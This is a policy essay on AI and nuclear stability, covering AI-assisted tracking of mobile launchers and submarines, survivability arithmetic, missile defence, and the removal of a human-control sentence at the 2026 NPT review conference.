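Merging data helps because a second sensor can rule out most of the first one's mistakes, as it can with false alarms. Suppose there are a million other vehicles for every launcher, and a model mistakes 0.01 per cent of them for launchers. It will report about 100 false targets for each real one, a ratio that Fetter and Sankaran also give. If an independent sensor wrongly confirms 1 per cent of those mistakes, about one false target remains for each real one.

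### Clouds, decoys and a very large ocean

The checks on a launcher's identity are independent only if the other side doesn't try to fool them all at once. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. It would have weighed about as much as a loaded commercial lorry and been indistinguishable in satellite images from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. A state can also use landlines instead of radios, or surround each real transmitter with hundreds of cheap decoys. Generative AI could make the decoys' signals more convincing, so AI could help states hide launchers as well as find them.

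Ordinary cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which coincide over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Using a year of weather data, Fetter and Sankaran calculated that cameras could observe two US submarine bases and two bomber bases at the same moment less than 1 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it does not solve the problem of look-alikes.

Trained models can also report high confidence when they are wrong. The US Air Force tested a target-recognition program that had learned from images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. The press reported this test in 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. But better models would not remove the whole problem, because states may not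 practise all their wartime tricks in peacetime, and an attacker cannot train or test a model on tricks it has not seen.

The attacker then has to hit the launchers it has found. A launcher can drive away during the half hour or so that a long-range missile takes to arrive. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target information in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the link. The United States would therefore have to bombard every place the launcher could have reached. According to Fetter and Sankaran, this takes up to a dozen warheads if the launcher has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose between roads or leave them. Attacking 100 launchers would require 1,200 warheads at a dozen each, or 3,600 at three dozen each. The second figure is twice the number the United States has deployed.

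The ocean is even harder to search. US missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and stay within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a magnetic sensor, better than today's, that could detect a submarine from 5 kilometres away. With such sensors, searching the whole area once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft flying continuously, or 100,000 underwater drones. They would be more useful in a narrow strait, or for following a submarine that a navy had already found.

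Lieber and Press reply that submarines have been vulnerable before. At times during the Cold War, long before modern AI, the US Navy followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Those submarines were easier to hear than today's best, but so are China's. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rates China's Type 094 submarines as far noisier than their US and Russian counterparts. In a crisis, US and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. Britain's submarines are much quieter, but it may have only one at sea, so a single successful hunt could remove its whole hidden force.

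A disarming strike has to succeed against nearly all the targets at once. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.99^50). *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article in AI Frontiers, warns that a lead in AI could endanger deterrence, but accepts that a fully successful strike is nearly impossible today. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, suggests that a state with a large technological lead might be capable of such a strike, though not with enough certainty to justify the risk.

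This is reassuring about the chance of an attack, but less so about arms races. An attacker wants to be almost sure that no weapons will survive. The defender wants to be almost sure that enough will, so it still feels unsafe in a wide range of cases where nobody would dare to attack. Fetter and Sankaran believe a capable state should be able to defeat persistent tracking through hiding and deception, but they doubt governments will consider this enough without also building more weapons.

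### How many launchers would be enough

Suppose a government wants 50 mobile launchers to survive an attack, and the enemy has a probability q of finding and destroying each one. The average number of survivors is the size of the force multiplied by (1 − q), so the government needs:

50 / (1 − q)

| Chance of losing each launcher (q) | Launchers needed to keep 50 | Survivors from a force of 100 | Survivors if the force is cut to 50 |
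|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 20 | 10 |

As q rises, the required force grows slowly at first and then very fast. If q reached 0.95, the government would need 1,000 launchers and would probably look for another solution. It could improve its decoys and camouflage, since reducing q from 0.8 to 0.5 would have the same effect as adding 150 launchers. It could also plan to launch on warning, which costs less than a larger force but would again leave only a few minutes to decide, and that deadline creates demand for automated decisions.

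Whether the losses are independent does not change these averages, but it does affect how confident the government can be that enough launchers will survive. If the losses are independent and q is 0.5, a force of 100 will almost always have between 35 and 65 survivors. Now suppose the enemy's tracking method is equally likely to work against every launcher or against none. The average is still 50, but there is a 50 percent chance that none survives, and building more of the same launchers does not reduce it. This could realistically happen if all the launchers use the same radios or follow the same routine when they leave their bases. The best protection then is a different kind of weapon. The missiles on a submarine have a similar weakness, because they are all lost if the submarine is.

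Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran gives a rough idea of q under conditions that favoured the attacker. Israel had spent years preparing, infiltrated the Iranian military and smuggled drones into the country. According to CSIS, Israel claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, or a third of Iran's force. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained about 150 missiles, and the next ones contained only tens. At q = 1/3, a state would need 75 launchers for 50 to survive.

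This was a great success for a conventional war, but it would have been a disaster against nuclear weapons, because two-thirds of the launchers survived and Israel needed days to destroy the others. The same summer, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones hidden in cargo trucks, and experts cited by CSIS think it may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of those in working order. But the bombers were parked in the open at known bases, so the attack provides little evidence of how well anyone can track a moving target.

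### China's build-up as a test

China is the best test of the argument, because it is expanding its arsenal fastest and has long depended on mobile missiles. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected China's deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The estimate of 620 warheads for January 2026 is roughly in line with their forecast of 700. CSIS expects China to have built 350 new missile silos by the 2030s.

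Su and colleagues quote a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to which China and Russia increasingly feared that technology for finding mobile launchers would, once mature, threaten their ability to retaliate. They also cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which proposed truck-mounted missiles in case AI and new sensors made submarines easier to find. But these reports give the opinions of researchers and do not show why any government made a decision. They are not enough to support Su and colleagues' claim that the modernisation of nearly all nuclear arsenals is due "in large part" to emerging technologies such as AI.

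Silos are a strange response to the fear that missiles will be found, since private analysts located China's in commercial satellite images. Using a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, CSIS estimated that none of the current silos would survive a US nuclear attack. Even if China loaded all the new silos over the next decade, only two or three missiles would be left. The mobile missiles would do better if China had already put them on high alert, but in the 2030s as few as 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads, might survive. These results depend on public guesses about US accuracy and on how often US sensors would detect the launchers.

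China's silos make more sense as a way to use up the enemy's warheads. CSIS assumes that the United States would hold half its deployed weapons in reserve against Russia, leaving about 885. Aiming two at each of 350 silos would use 700. The other 185 could cover only about 15 mobile launchers, at a dozen warheads each. CSIS concludes that an attack on China would use too many warheads, and that conventional cruise missiles could not make up the difference because they could not reach silos deep inside the country. On this reading, better tracking of mobile launchers and more silos could be connected, because silos full of missiles protect the launchers by drawing warheads away from them, and don't have to be hidden to do so.

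Silos are also more useful if China can launch the missiles in them before an attack lands, which fits the Pentagon's assessment that China is moving towards an early-warning counterstrike. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, claimed in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before the enemy's weapons arrived. The warning system this requires is unfinished. CSIS counted three early-warning satellites in orbit. Su and colleagues report that China is adding several kinds of radar, but they found no direct link between AI and this work, although several nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning.

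Other explanations fit the build-up at least as well. Chinese strategists have expressed growing concern about conventional precision weapons and other non-nuclear threats to their forces. Missile defences give China a reason to have more warheads even if the United States cannot find any of China's launchers. Some experts think that China wants the status of a great power, or even nuclear superiority. CSIS concludes that China has several motives and that some of them conflict. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, took China's missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 as a reminder of how uncertain those motives remain.

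China's handling of its mobile launchers is a reason to doubt that fear of tracking is the main motive for its build-up. According to CSIS, China would lose most of these launchers in a surprise attack unless it changed how it disperses them. A government that feared tracking above all would presumably make that change first, since sending launchers out more often costs less than building hundreds of silos. But China may keep them at their bases for another reason, such as tight political control over the warheads. The build-up is therefore consistent with a fear of AI-assisted tracking but is weak evidence for it, and China might have built many of the same weapons without AI.

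### Missile defence has the same effect

In January 2025 President Trump announced the "Golden Dome for America", a plan to greatly strengthen US air and missile defences. Its effect on an opponent's calculation does not depend on AI. A missile that an interceptor destroys in flight is as useless for retaliation as one destroyed on the ground. If m is the chance that the defence stops each missile, a state that wants 50 single-warhead missiles to get through needs:

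50 / ((1 − q)(1 − m))

With no tracking and m = 0.5, the answer is 100, the same as with q = 0.5 and no defence. If q and m are both 0.5, the answer is 200. Tracking and missile defence make each other more valuable, since a defence that could never stop a full attack might cope with the warheads left after a first strike. CSIS points out that the 30 or so Chinese warheads in its model are within the range of "limited" attacks that supporters of better US defences hope to stop. At m = 0.9, three of them would get through.

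Missile defence has affected arsenals before, notably when Russia abandoned START II in 2002. Two decades later, Russia and China jointly condemned US plans to combine global missile defence with precise non-nuclear weapons that could be used "for disarming strikes". Su and colleagues say that Pakistan has developed missiles with several warheads partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI, though one of their sources is a Pakistani research centre, which has an interest in blaming India.

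Su and colleagues describe another route from conventional weapons to nuclear automation in their account of the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later claimed that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. No cut in nuclear warheads would remove that incentive, because it came from a conventional missile.

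### Cuts combined with other limits

Supporters of reductions can reply that governments should limit missile defence and tracking when they cut warheads. Missile defence is the easier of the two to limit because inspectors can count interceptors, and the United States and the Soviet Union restricted them by treaty in 1972. Blair and his colleagues' plan for smaller forces also depended on limiting missile defence. CSIS suggests a compromise in which the United States would build short-range defences around its own missile silos. These would protect US weapons but could not shield cities, so China could still retaliate. Trump, by contrast, presented the Golden Dome as a defence of the country.

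Limits on tracking would be much harder to agree on. Companies sell radar images to ordinary customers, and armies need the same images for conventional war. Governments also use satellites to check compliance with arms control treaties, so a ban on observing missile bases would make cuts harder to verify. States could promise not to follow each other's missile submarines, but a navy that followed them anyway would try to keep it secret.

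Governments might do better to limit the weapons that would use the tracking data. A treaty could forbid long-range nuclear missiles that accept new targets in flight, which the United States has so far chosen not to have. Reductions would also help directly, which Lieber and Press's argument understates. They would leave an attacker fewer targets to hit, but also fewer warheads to hit them with. At a dozen warheads for each launcher, 1,770 warheads could cover about 147 launchers, and 600 could cover 50. Deep US cuts would therefore lower q for China's mobile missiles, however good US satellites became. The cuts would not help if drones or conventional missiles could destroy those missiles instead.

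Kimball's proposed freeze would not require China to give anything up, but AI could still make China's existing force easier to destroy. If all of China's estimated 550 launchers held missiles and q rose from 0.5 to 0.8 during the freeze, the number expected to survive an attack would fall from 275 to 110. China would then want to leave the freeze unless it could compensate with decoys or new hiding places, so the agreement would have to permit these while still letting the other side count launchers.

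The objection is therefore strongest against asking a weaker state to cut first. CSIS expects China to remain reluctant about arms control until its forces are closer to those of the United States in quality as well as number. The objection is weaker against cuts by the United States, which has many warheads on quiet submarines. A smaller US force could also destroy far fewer of its rivals' launchers. Washington's reluctance to cut comes more from facing Russia and China at once than from fear that AI will find its submarines.

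## What nonproliferation contributes

Reductions and lower alert levels would change the forces of states that already have nuclear weapons, whereas nonproliferation aims to stop other states from acquiring them. Nonproliferation could help to limit AI by keeping down the number of governments with a nuclear command system to automate, and by giving states a forum, the NPT, in which to agree on a rule about human control.

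### Counting pairs and counting states

In any pair of nuclear-armed states, each might mistake the other's actions for an attack. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n states, so nine states form 36 pairs and twelve would form 66. The number of pairs would therefore rise by 83 per cent when the number of states rose by a third.

Counting every pair of nuclear-armed states overstates the danger, because most pairs are not rivals. Britain and France do not plan for war with each other, and neither do Israel and India. On a rough count, only seven pairs see each other as likely nuclear opponents: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China. States usually want nuclear weapons because of one or two particular enemies, so three new arsenals might raise the count from seven to between 10 and 13. That is far fewer than the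 66 possible pairs, although at the top of the range the count of rivals would grow by about the same proportion as the count of all pairs.

The total risk that a mistake inside some state's own command system will cause a launch rises with the number of nuclear states, whoever their rivals are. Suppose, for illustration, that each state has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching by mistake in any given year (nobody knows the real figure). Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 36 per cent with nine states and 45 per cent with twelve. If the three newcomers were each five times as likely as the others to launch by mistake, the chance with twelve would be 70 per cent. The value of nonproliferation therefore depends heavily on whether new nuclear states would run their forces less safely than the existing nine.

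More arsenals would also make some warnings harder to interpret. A missile fired from a submarine does not reveal who owns the submarine, and a government with three possible attackers might want software to work out which one fired it. Engineers would have almost no real cases to train it on.

### Whether new nuclear states would automate sooner

Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green made an early version of this argument in their 2019 paper *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, writing that states are more likely to use risky forms of autonomy when they fear losing their second-strike capability. A new nuclear state would have good reason to fear this, because it would probably have only a few warheads at bases its enemy could find, no warning satellites, and perhaps a hostile neighbour whose missiles could arrive within minutes.

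Submarines would protect a new nuclear state's weapons but take decades to develop. It would be much cheaper to let officers launch without a new order if they lost contact with headquarters, or to have a machine launch in that situation. A dictator might even prefer the machine because, unlike the officers, it could not join a coup.

But fear of coups, theft and accidents can lead a government to store its warheads apart from its missiles, which prevents both officers and software from launching quickly. A young nuclear state may also lack the engineers and test data to build an automated system it trusts. The theory therefore doesn't settle what a new nuclear state would do.

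North Korea is the best example for the argument. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the weapons, and South Korea has openly planned to attack the North's leadership in a war, so North Korea has the motive the theory predicts. The law doesn't make clear who or what would carry out the strike. "Automatically" could refer to software, to officers with standing orders, or to a threat meant mainly to deter an attack on Kim.

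Pakistan and India fit the theory less well. Pakistan may want software that assesses incoming Indian missiles faster, as Su and colleagues inferred, but it appears to store its warheads apart from its missiles, so a faster assessment would not let it launch a nuclear weapon within seconds. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not retaliate. Pakistan's leaders evidently did not feel they had to respond at once, though one peacetime accident is weak evidence about a war. There is no public evidence that either country lets software make any part of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though India publishes almost nothing on the subject.

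The Soviet Union also complicates the theory, because it had the world's largest arsenal when it built Perimeter out of fear for its leaders' lives. New nuclear states may well be quicker to automate, but North Korea is the only example so far, and only a partial one.

Nonproliferation can also conflict with reductions. NATO members told the NPT review conference in 2026 that sharing US nuclear weapons stops other European states from seeking their own. If they are right, US cuts that alarmed its allies could lead them to build their own weapons, with new command systems to control them. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) rejects this argument, saying that praising nuclear deterrence encourages proliferation and noting that several European countries are openly discussing nuclear weapons of their own. France is trying a third approach, a larger arsenal and closer nuclear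 cooperation with eight European partners. This runs counter to reductions, but it adds no new command system as long as the French president alone decides on nuclear use.

### Article VI and the complaint about disarmament

The NPT does not regulate how states command their nuclear weapons. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from transferring control of them to "any recipient whatsoever", but the negotiators had in mind governments and armed groups, not computer programs. A rule on AI would therefore have to come from the review conferences, where members meet about every five years and adopt political commitments by consensus. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not take part, though other members do not accept that North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was legally valid.

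States that want a rule on human control usually present it as part of disarmament. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must also bring the disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. Neither the treaty nor the court set a deadline. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states went further and gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

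Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five have not kept these promises. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states that includes US allies such as Japan, Germany and Australia, wrote in its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) that progress had stalled after decades of reductions. At the conference, Costa Rica said the nonproliferation regime could not survive without progress on disarmament. Brazil rejected the excuse that the times were too tense, saying there is no "perfect political context".

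The nuclear-weapon states deny that they are in breach. France told the conference that it complied fully with its disarmament obligations, even as it announced an "upward adjustment" to its arsenal. NATO said it remained committed to the goal of Article VI, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence while blasting Russia and China*. The nuclear-weapon states' best defence is that the United States and Russia have cut their stockpiles by almost 90 per cent, and that Article VI requires negotiations but sets no date for finishing them. This defence is harder to make now that New START is no longer in force, because no talks on a successor are under way and stockpiles are growing.

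The dispute matters for AI because it could eventually weaken nonproliferation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs. Sethi and Samudra (2026) state in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that nonproliferation cannot hold without disarmament. If this is true, arms reductions help to limit AI indirectly by preserving the treaty, which limits the number of states with nuclear command systems.

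The record gives this argument only limited support. States have complained about Article VI for decades, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Most members seem to stay because they don't want nuclear weapons or don't want their neighbours to have them.

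Sethi and Samudra also identify a more immediate danger, that when nuclear-armed states attack states without nuclear weapons, other states will reconsider their security. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. A government that wanted nuclear weapons to deter such an attack would hardly change its mind if the United States cut its deployed warheads from 1,770 to 1,000.

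### How a sentence on human control disappeared

The 2026 review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was the first good test of whether the NPT could produce a rule on AI. In January, Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) had urged members to take up the subject, in *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore*. Mexico had already won a UN General Assembly resolution on human control in 2025, but the subject was still new to the NPT. The twelve-state group's March paper listed "potentially disruptive new technologies" among many risks but did not name AI.

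On the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the UN's position that humanity must never cede control over nuclear weapons (RTTNews, *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns*, 2026). The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, then included a version of this position in his first draft of the final document. He circulated this "zero draft" on 6 May, unusually early, to leave more time for negotiation.

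The zero draft called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), but several wanted the text to require human control over decisions to use the weapons. That would have been an improvement, because a state could claim to control its weapons by guarding and locking them even if software decided when to fire. Several states also complained that the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command.

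Viet's next draft, "Rev. 1" of 13 May, partly accommodated them. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that a new phrase in paragraph 60 referred to the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence". Another draft followed on 17 May. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026) reports that Viet moved the talks into closed sessions on 19 May because two full public sessions had not been enough to get through the comments on the preamble.

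Sethi and Samudra list a broad group of supporters of human control, including the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia argued that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, and Viet left it out of the final draft, issued at midnight as the last day began. The table compares the early drafts with the final one, using accounts by the UN, the Arms Control Association, and Sethi and Samudra.

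| Subject | Early drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Maintain it over nuclear weapons at all times | Removed |
| Emerging technologies | Reduce the risks, "in particular" from AI | Discuss both risks and benefits |
| No first use | Nuclear-weapon states should adopt it | Removed |
| New START | Negotiate a successor | Removed |
| Humanitarian harm | Comes from "any use" of nuclear weapons | Comes from "nuclear war" |

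The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) also notes that the conference dropped a passage on interference with command systems and on "entanglement", in which conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Both are among the ways AI outside nuclear command could cause a nuclear crisis, so the promise about who decides to use nuclear weapons was not the only loss relevant to AI.

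Russia has not explained its objection in any detail, so it is hard to interpret. If Russia meant that nobody intends to automate nuclear decisions, it could have accepted the sentence without giving anything up. It might have feared that other states would go on to ask about Perimeter, or it might simply dislike outsiders setting rules for its command system.

Accounts also differ over how far the other nuclear-weapon states were responsible. InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI wording in earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states as a group, and infer that they want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later talks. The evidence for this motive is thin, since the United States, Britain, France and China had all publicly endorsed human control over nuclear use.

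There is better evidence that the other four were content to see the sentence dropped. Elbahtimy notes in *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* that the United States, Britain and France had voted with Russia against Mexico's General Assembly resolution. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Because the conference required consensus, the other four could stay silent on human control while Russia objected.

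### Why the conference failed anyway

A dispute over Iran was the main reason the conference ended without a final document, the third in a row to do so. The last draft included a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to be named, and also objected that the text no longer condemned attacks on its nuclear facilities. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Viet could have put the draft to a decision and forced one side to block it in public. He chose not to, and later said that no single state had blocked consensus.

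Other disputes could also have prevented agreement on the document. South Korea and Japan were unhappy that Viet had deleted a paragraph on North Korea after Russia objected. European states wanted a reference to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies. Chatham House adds that Russia, China and Iran also blocked Viet's attempt to reach agreement on procedural reforms alone.

Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the NPT review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. The dispute over Iran did not cause this failure, because the final draft contained no commitment to human control. The United States said it had been ready to accept that draft, and the members would have adopted it if Iran had accepted it too. The next review conference is in 2031.

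Nor do the drafts show that a lack of disarmament doomed the sentence on AI. Russia did not reportedly mention disarmament when it objected, and states that were angry about Article VI did not withhold their support for human control. The sentence disappeared along with many others that asked the five to change their policies. Reductions might have helped by improving relations among the five, but earlier conferences provide little evidence that they would have:

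- In 1985, with arsenals near their Cold War peak, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus.
- In 2010, members agreed on a detailed action plan weeks after the signing of New START.
- In 2015, with New START in force, the conference failed because of a dispute over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but regional disputes seem to explain failure better than arsenal size does. Chatham House recommends keeping these disputes out of review conferences and urges the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss new technologies among themselves in a forum they have used since 2007. China has shown little interest in a separate US proposal for multilateral talks on strategic stability.

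### The Latin American precedent

Some states without nuclear weapons have found another way to restrain the nuclear powers. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in Mexico City in 1967, made Latin America the first populated region to ban nuclear weapons. Its members may not make, test, acquire or host them. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. In a separate protocol, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members. All five had ratified the protocol by 1979.

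The Treaty of Tlatelolco is an important counterexample to the strongest claim about reductions, because the five nuclear-weapon states accepted a legal limit on how they could use nuclear weapons while the world total was still rising towards its 1986 peak. Anduiza goes further, calling the treaty a viable alternative to today's failing nuclear agreements.

The treaty also shows how a rule can spread, because governments that were ready could bring it into force for themselves without waiting for the rest. Argentina and Brazil did not fully take part until 1994, and Cuba, where the Soviet Union had placed missiles in 1962, stayed out until 2002. States could introduce a rule on AI in the same way, starting with the nuclear powers that already accept human control. An NPT conference cannot do this because a single objection can block it.

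But Tlatelolco required little of the nuclear powers, since none of them expected to fight a nuclear war in Latin America. They have been much less willing to accept zones that might restrict their forces. None of the five has ratified the equivalent protocol for Southeast Asia, where the zone includes waters their navies use. A rule on AI would apply to command systems on their own territory, which are among their most closely guarded. Members of a zone can check their own territory for missiles, but they cannot inspect Russian or American command software.

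### The nuclear ban treaty

The members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have no nuclear weapons to automate, but the treaty could help turn opinion against automation in other countries. UA.News reports that the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. The meeting was due to end on 4 December with an action plan for the next five years.

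The clearest warnings about AI came from Fausto, the Mexican diplomat, at the ICAN forum the day before the conference opened. He said that AI could build bias and false information into military responses. According to Karim, he also said that governments would have to keep track of complex software while trying to read the intentions of other states. The conference itself had other priorities, of which Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) singled out disarmament verification and help for communities harmed by nuclear use and testing. Delegates were still working on the action plan at the start of December, so it was not yet clear whether it would mention AI.

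Even a strong statement on AI would have come from states with no nuclear command systems. NATO says the treaty does not change its members' legal obligations. Japan, which relies on US nuclear protection, did not attend the conference. Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor of the Hiroshima bombing, criticised Japan's absence.

### Whether norms can reach the nuclear-armed states

One objection is that only nuclear-armed states can automate a nuclear launch, and they care least about these norms. They stay out of the ban treaty, and the five that belong to the NPT can remove any sentence they dislike.

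The history of nuclear testing supports the argument that norms have force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because it lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Yet North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998, although the United States accuses China of a small one in 2020. Supporters of norms could also argue that states would not bother to delete words that had no force, but this argument is weak, since deleting a sentence from a draft takes almost no effort.

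The test ban also did better than human control at the 2026 conference. The United States tried to remove language supporting the ban, but most other members resisted, and Flatoff and Kimball report that the final draft still urged the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it. Its defenders had a treaty signed by 187 states and earlier NPT documents endorsing it, while supporters of human control had only a General Assembly resolution a few months old. An NPT conference is apparently better at protecting an established norm than at creating a new one, so states would probably have to build support for a rule on AI elsewhere before bringing it back in 2031.

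A global network of sensors can detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions, so a government knows that others will probably find out if it breaks the testing norm. A norm on AI, however, would lack this advantage, because no such network can detect a change to software inside a command post.

Some states without nuclear weapons also have practical influence, because they host parts of other countries' command systems. The United States uses a radar in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and a ground station in Australia to detect missile launches. Either government could ask for assurances about how software handles the data before agreeing to an upgrade. Asking would risk a quarrel with the ally that protects them, which may be why allies have so far put more effort into wording at the UN.

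Nuclear-armed states can also act without any agreement. NTI's *Risky Business* points to fail-safe measures, the steps a government takes on its own to prevent accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use of its weapons. A state has good reason to take such steps whatever it thinks of the NPT, since it would suffer from its own accidental launch. Because this restraint comes from self-interest, it does not require nonproliferation, but a government that decided automation made it safer could adopt automation for the same reason.

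The objection is weaker against the other contribution of nonproliferation, which is to prevent new nuclear-armed states. The NPT can do this without persuading the existing nuclear-armed states to change their policies. It needs only the continued support of states without nuclear weapons, most of which have supported it for more than half a century. Preventing a tenth nuclear-armed state does not remove AI from the nine existing command systems, but it prevents the creation of others, some of which might have been more dangerous.

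## Agreements on human control reached without arms reductions

Events since 2022 provide a rough test of the claim that no limit on AI will last without arms reductions. Russia and the United States let their last treaty limits lapse, and several other states enlarged their arsenals. Over the same years, the United States, Britain, France and China promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. If the claim is right, these promises should prove short-lived or too weak to count as limits.

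### How the last limits on arsenals ended

In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. It stopped sharing the data the treaty required and ruled out inspections, but said it would stay within the limits on warheads, missiles and bombers. The United States had already broken off separate talks on strategic stability because of the invasion, so the two governments had little opportunity to work on a successor treaty.

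In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a "good idea". But as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), the Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February 2026 that the United States had never formally replied, and the treaty expired the next day. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed keeping to the limits for six months. A Russian spokesman confirmed this, but US officials did not. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

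The expiry of New START removed the last legally binding limits on the two largest arsenals, but it may not have changed their size much. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated the treaty, warned senators that if Washington exceeded the limits first, Russia could quickly outpace it in adding warheads to missiles. As with a promise about AI, either government can drop this informal limit at any time, and neither can send inspectors to confirm that the other is keeping it.

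The United States and China have set conditions for a new treaty that are hard to reconcile. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, told a conference in Geneva that the US priorities were to take all Russian nuclear weapons into account, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out, and to address the growth of China's stockpile. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", because Russia and the United States had "special and primary responsibilities" to cut their arsenals first. The US stockpile is about six times as large as China's, so the US terms would require China to accept limits while it had far fewer weapons, and China's terms would require the United States to make cuts while China kept building.

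Washington has also been inconsistent about how much it needs China in an arms deal. Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia alone. Six weeks later Christopher Yeaw, another senior State Department official, said the United States had proposed multilateral talks. Kimball writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that by December there were still no negotiations with either country.

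### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. After 80 minutes of talks they issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. The first three points deal with United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the only one on nuclear weapons, the leaders agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention arms cuts or AI.

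Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and all five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Kimball points out that the three leaders in Shenzhen left out the "ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons", which the five had also affirmed in 2022. He considers the promised dialogue useful but "woefully insufficient", because the five have held regular nuclear talks for years without agreeing on any limits.

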